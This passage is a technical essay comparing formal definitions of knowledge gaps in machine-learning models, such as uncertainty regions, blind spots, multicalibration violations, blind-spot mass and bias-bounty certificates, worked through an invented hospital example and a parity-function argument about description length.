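Most proposals are versions of one problem, which has these ingredients:

- a model f, or a learning procedure that produces models
- a distribution P of inputs
- an uncertainty score u and a threshold τ, which give the target region T = {x : u(x) ≥ τ}
- a description language L and a limit k on length

Let [d] be the region that a description d names. The problem is to find the d in L, with length at most k, that minimises

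mismatch(d) = P(X in T but not in [d]) + P(X in [d] but not in T)

For the invented hospital, let u be the stated error and τ be 20%. The target region then consists of the 200 tested patients aged 75 or older and the 150 untested younger patients, who together make up 35% of the validation patients. If L allows only conjunctions of at most two conditions, the best description is "age 75+ and test done". Its mismatch is 15%, because it misses all the untested younger patients. Allowing two conjunctions joined by "or" brings the mismatch to zero.

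The best description also depends on how heavily each kind of mismatch is weighted. If missing a patient whose prediction is uncertain counts five times as much as including one whose prediction is reliable, "all patients" scores better than every conjunction of one or two conditions, although it doesn't help doctors identify the uncertain predictions. The choice of P also matters. If analysts estimate P from the hospital's records, which include no children, then what a description implies about children doesn't affect the mismatch.

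### What existing formulations fix

| Formulation | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Impact function (Sutton and colleagues) | A model, a distribution of candidate materials, conjunctions of inequalities | The loss, the length limit, the weight of size against error |
| Blind spot (Plumb and colleagues) | A model and a finite set of labelled images | The performance measure, how much worse is "significantly worse", what makes a set coherent |
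| Empty ball (*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*) | The training data, the model's feature space, straight-line distance | The radius that counts as a gap, any description in words |
| Multicalibration violation (*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*) | The difference between stated and true probabilities | The collection of groups, their minimum size, the tolerated difference |

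The impact function has no threshold and therefore no target region. The measure of error is also a choice. Sutton and colleagues searched with relative error because absolute error was more closely tied to the quantity the models predicted.

In Plumb and colleagues' definition, a blind spot contains only images from a given dataset, so the definition doesn't determine which new images belong to it. The definition uses the word "coherent" in place of the description language, so people have to recognise the concept that unites the images.

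Later researchers have tried to measure coherence. Konforti and colleagues rank slices by a score between 0 and 1 that combines shared wrong predictions with closeness to the slice's centre. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) argue that there was no proper measure of coherence that worked without extra information, such as predefined slice labels. Their measure uses the geometry of the data. The two measures could disagree about photographs of a car taken from gradually changing angles, since neighbouring photographs are similar but those at the ends may be far from the centre.

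In multicalibration, the description language is the collection of groups, which might contain all conjunctions of four attributes or all small decision trees. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) looks for subpopulations that the model has implicitly learned, in order to catch groups outside the collection. A violation can also specify more than a region. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026), it consists of a subgroup, a test applied to the model's scores, and a sign for the direction of the error.

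### Eight requirements

An ideal description of a knowledge gap would meet eight requirements:

1. It is true of the region, so most inputs that fit it are unreliable.
2. It misses few unreliable inputs.
3. It is readable.
4. Analysts can check it with a finite amount of data.
5. It applies even where there are no data.
6. It survives retraining on the same data.
7. It stays the same if someone encodes the features differently.
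8. It names something that new knowledge would remove.

Someone could reject several of these. For example, a doctor who only needs a warning may not care whether new knowledge would help, and an auditor may reject any claim about inputs for which there is no data.

A description of where a model errs can be true without locating the problem. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) points out that a difference between two groups can arise because one group is concentrated where the model errs for everyone, or because the model treats similar members of the two groups differently. Suppose the error rate is 30% in one region of the input space and 5% elsewhere, for everyone. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B fall in the high-error region, their error rates are 25% and 10%. "Members of group A" is then a true description of a group with many errors, but a developer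 should look at the high-error region instead.

A description must also refer only to what people can know before the outcome. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* gives the example of a city where the forecast is an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The forecast is far too pessimistic about the two sunny days, but nobody could have identified them in advance. The general form excludes "sunny days" because [d] has to be a region of input space.

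Readability is the hardest requirement to formalise. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability as mainly a property of a model's form, independent of data and domain knowledge. For example, Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. By that standard, limiting a description's length might be enough to make it readable. But Barlow's condition on feature 1456 also has a simple form, so a definition for knowledge gaps has to account for which terms the reader understands.

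### A short phrase and half a million conjunctions

Suppose a model has n yes-or-no features, each recorded as 1 or 0, and is uncertain exactly when an odd number of them are 1. With three features, the uncertain inputs are 001, 010, 100 and 111. The phrase "an odd number of ones" describes this region for any n, but a disjunction of conjunctions needs 2^(n−1) terms:

1. Take a conjunction that leaves out one of the features. Changing that feature turns an odd number of ones into an even number, or the reverse, but the input still fits the conjunction. The conjunction therefore covers some inputs outside the region.
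2. An exact description can use only conjunctions that specify all n features, and each of these covers a single input.
3. The region contains 2^(n−1) inputs, so the description needs that many conjunctions.

With 20 features, that is 524,288. Accepting a less accurate conjunction doesn't help, because any conjunction that leaves out a feature covers as many certain inputs as uncertain ones, so its precision is 50% if all inputs are equally common.

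The hospital's region of high stated uncertainty is an example of the same problem with two features, "75 or over" and "not tested". The model's stated uncertainty is high when exactly one of them holds, so a single conjunction could not describe the region.

Adding "an odd number of" to the formula language would solve this case, but no language has short descriptions for most regions. Five yes-or-no features give 32 possible inputs and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible regions. There are only about 2.1 million descriptions of up to 20 bits, so fewer than one region in 2,000 can have its own. A description can therefore be true, have few misses and be readable only if the region is one that the language can describe briefly.

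A richer language also makes checking harder because it allows more descriptions. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word phrases. With 1,000 patients per phrase, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±0.22 for this many phrases, compared with ±0.09 for the 76,000 rules. Testing a single phrase on fresh data again avoids the larger margin. The reader's effort is a separate matter. For example, anyone who applies "an odd number of ones" to 20 features must check all 20.

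Computation sets another limit. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* proves that learning a multicalibrated model is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which roughly means finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance even if no rule in the class fits the data perfectly. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), estimating the multicalibration error of an existing model can be even harder than learning a multicalibrated one.

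### Encoding the same inputs differently

Changing how one feature is encoded can make a short rule long. In the example with 20 features, we could replace the last feature with a new one that is 1 when an odd number of the original 20 are 1. This loses no information, because anyone can work out the old feature from the new one and the other 19.

| Region | Conjunctions needed, old encoding | Conjunctions needed, new encoding |
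|---|---|---|
| An odd number of the original features are 1 | 524,288 | 1 |
| The original last feature is 1 | 1 | 524,288 |

Both regions contain the same inputs as before. A definition that gave the same answer under every encoding could not favour short descriptions, because relabelling the inputs can turn any region into any other with the same number of inputs. All regions of that size would have to count as equally easy to describe.

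The practical remedy is to write descriptions in a fixed set of features separate from the model's own representation, as Sutton and colleagues did for crystals. They add that if each model's domain were described in its own representation, the domains of different models could not be compared. Developers can then change the model's encoding without changing the available descriptions, but the result still depends on the choice of descriptive features. Roberts and colleagues explain uncertainty with concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's feature space that correspond to concepts. Retraining can change that space, so analysts would have to find the directions again.

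Encoding also affects definitions based on counting records. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, divide inputs into states, such as combinations of age band and diagnosis, and add up the probabilities of all states with fewer than τ records:

B(τ) = Σ P(s), summed over states s with fewer than τ records

Suppose the data contain 100 patients spread evenly over ten age bands, and τ is 5. Each band has ten records, so B is zero. Analysts then also divide each band by sex and by whether patients had a blood test, which makes 40 states. If the patients are spread evenly over these states, each has two or three records, so B rises to 100% even though the model and the patients are the same.

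Pal and colleagues saw a milder version in data from wearable sensors. When they defined states by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement as well as the type of activity, the number of observed states rose from 14 to 78 and B increased. They regard the value of B computed from coarse states as a lower bound on the true value. But if every patient counts as a separate state, B is 100% for any τ above 1, so the definition needs a criterion for when to stop dividing states.

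They also derive what they call an accuracy ceiling from B. The formula only averages the accuracy in well-supported and poorly supported states, weighted by their probabilities. If B is 95% and accuracy is 99% in well-supported states and 98% in poorly supported ones, overall accuracy is still about 98%. A high B therefore limits accuracy only if the model predicts badly in states with few records.

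### Regions that nobody can check

Without further assumptions, the hospital's data are consistent with any error rate for children. A definition must therefore either leave children out or rely on an assumption that cannot be tested with those data.

Analysts can check that a region is empty, for example by measuring the radius of an empty ball. The preprint *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* proposes this measure, but its results section is still blank, so it contains no evidence that a large radius goes with more mistakes.

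*Big Holes in Big Data* (2017) uses boxes instead of balls. It defines a hole as a maximal empty hyper-rectangle, a box with no data inside but at least one data point on each side. A box is a conjunction of ranges, so it has a readable description, such as "age between 10 and 80". But the ages below 18 at the hospital don't qualify, because there are no younger patients on the other side. Any dataset has a large number of holes, so someone must decide which ones matter.

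Choosing gaps by distance alone can give poor results. *Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (2026) looks for gaps in a collection of documents laid out on a map, rather than gaps in a model's predictions. The 16 grid points furthest from any document all lay on the map's outer edge, outside the collection's subject matter rather than in gaps within it. Their average reliability, by the paper's own measure, was 0.001, compared with 0.761 for gaps chosen by a method that also required support from nearby documents.

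It is sometimes possible to estimate how much is missing without knowing where. The Good–Turing estimate, which Pal and colleagues build on, puts the total probability of unseen states at

(number of states seen exactly once) / (number of records)

If 30 of 1,000 patients each have a combination of diagnoses that no one else in the data has, about 3% of future patients should have a combination that is absent from the data, assuming they come from the same distribution. This estimate doesn't identify the missing combinations or show whether the model would be wrong about them. The results Pal and colleagues report instead use observed frequencies as the probabilities. That method gives every unseen state a probability of zero, so it cannot measure what is absent from the data.

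Claims about empty regions can also rest on an explicit assumption. *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (Butler, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses Gaussian processes, models that assume how strongly outcomes at different inputs are related. Its score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the data have reduced the uncertainty about a prediction. A simple score of this kind is the share of the initial variance that the data remove. If the only record is a noise-free one of an 18-year-old, the score for a ten-year-old is the square of the assumed correlation between outcomes at the two ages, so it is 0.81 if the correlation is 0.9 but 0.09 if it is 0.3. Records of adults help to choose between these correlations only if outcomes vary with age in the same way among children.

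### Certificates that a gap can be closed

Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, formalise the requirement that new knowledge would help. Their framework invites outsiders to find groups on which a model f does badly. Each participant must submit a group g together with a model h that does better on it. The pair is a certificate of sub-optimality if

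P(g) ≥ μ and (loss of f on g) − (loss of h on g) ≥ Δ

A certificate for some positive μ and Δ exists exactly when f performs worse than the best possible model with the same features. This rules out groups that are simply hard to predict, such as partly hidden faces in face recognition.

In the hospital example, suppose a new model trained on recent records makes 12 errors on the 50 untested patients over 75, instead of 20. The group has a probability of 0.05, and the improvement is 0.16. Using the new model only for this group reduces the total from 118 errors to 110. If every accepted certificate had to have at least these values, the process could accept at most 1/(0.05 × 0.16) = 125 certificates, because the loss cannot fall below zero. If the errors for tested patients over 75 are all due to noise, there would be no certificate for that group.

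A certificate shows that a better model exists, but not that f lacked data, since f might just have been too simple. The group can also be arbitrarily complex, so a readable definition would have to take g from a description language. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't detect problems with people missing from the data, or improvements that would need features nobody collected. It therefore gives no certificate for the hospital's children, or for patients whose outcomes depend on unrecorded care at home. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest that if a group's error stays high despite many participants, this is a sign that the group needs better data.

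### Whose gap it is

A gap can be defined as a property of one trained model. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, which proposes keeping a permanent record of a model's behaviour. The record includes a readable substitute that must match the model on every available observation, but isn't guaranteed to match it on untried inputs. Treating the model as fixed suits an auditor who examines one release, but retraining could make the record out of date.

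For a developer who retrains every month, the gap belongs more naturally to the learning procedure. The score could then be

u(x) = probability that a newly trained model is wrong about x

where the probability covers the random choices in training and, if desired, the sampling of the data. If ten training runs produce ten models that are all wrong about one patient, and only three that are wrong about another, a threshold of 0.5 includes only the first patient. The model in use might still be wrong about both. Such a gap should survive a new random start but disappear when the developer adds the right data.

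*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the dependence on existing knowledge explicit. The true answer varies randomly along a line of possible questions, and the model knows it only at scattered points. Between neighbouring known points a and b, the variance is

σ²(x) = c × (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

where c is the variance that the answer gains per unit of distance. For the clinical model, with known points at ages 10 and 80, the variance is 17.5c at age 45 but only about 1.9c at age 12. The paper calls this uncertainty irreducible given what the model knows. One known point at 45 would nevertheless reduce it to zero there, so "irreducible" holds only for a fixed state of knowledge.

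The gap can also lie with the people who use or commission a model. Doctors who already know that the hospital changed its treatment of untested older patients may learn little from a rule that identifies those patients. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* cites a health score that was approximately calibrated for costs across racial groups. Black patients incurred lower costs at the same level of illness, so the score understated their need for care. The people who used cost as a measure of need were relying on the wrong outcome, and no description of the model's errors in predicting cost would have shown this.

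### One definition or several

The argument for several definitions is that people make different decisions. Ruggieri and Pugnana state separate formal problems for abstaining, passing a case to another model, and passing it to a person. Even abstention has two common forms. One limits the error rate among answered cases and answers as many as possible, while the other sets a minimum share of cases to answer and minimizes the error rate.

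If the hospital's analysts accept or reject whole groups and limit the error rate to 8%, they answer for the 750 patients under 75, with an error rate of 6.4%, and the gap is everyone over 75. If they must instead answer at least 90% of cases, the gap is only the untested patients over 75. Each gap is correct for its purpose, although both come from the same model and error rates.

This example also supports a shared definition, because both forms rank the groups in the same order and differ only in where they stop. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a theoretical analysis showing that abstention based on costs and abstention based on limits have similar optimal strategies. A common target would also make methods comparable. But the decision to defer to a person depends on that person's errors, and the decision to collect data depends on how much the new data would reduce error, so either can produce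 a different order. These formal problems also don't require a readable region, and Ruggieri and Pugnana describe the literature on explaining why a model abstains or defers as "rather limited".

Müller and colleagues suggest a compromise for explanations in general, in which different people query one shared record. They argue that separately produced explanations of the same model can be incompatible. For knowledge gaps, the record could list each group's size, observed error, stated error, ensemble disagreement and number of training records. Doctors and data collectors could then apply their own definitions to the same figures, though only for the groups and features that someone had chosen to record.

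The case for several definitions is stronger, because some of the conflicts are logical. Any definition that favors short descriptions depends on how the data is encoded, and claims about empty regions cannot be checked using the data alone. The general form is still useful as a list of choices to report. For the hospital, a report might state that it covers the current model and current patients, counts an error rate above 30% as unreliable, and allows descriptions to have two conditions. It would give the rule "age 75+ and no test" with the 20 errors among 50 patients, and list children separately as a group with no records and an unknown error rate.
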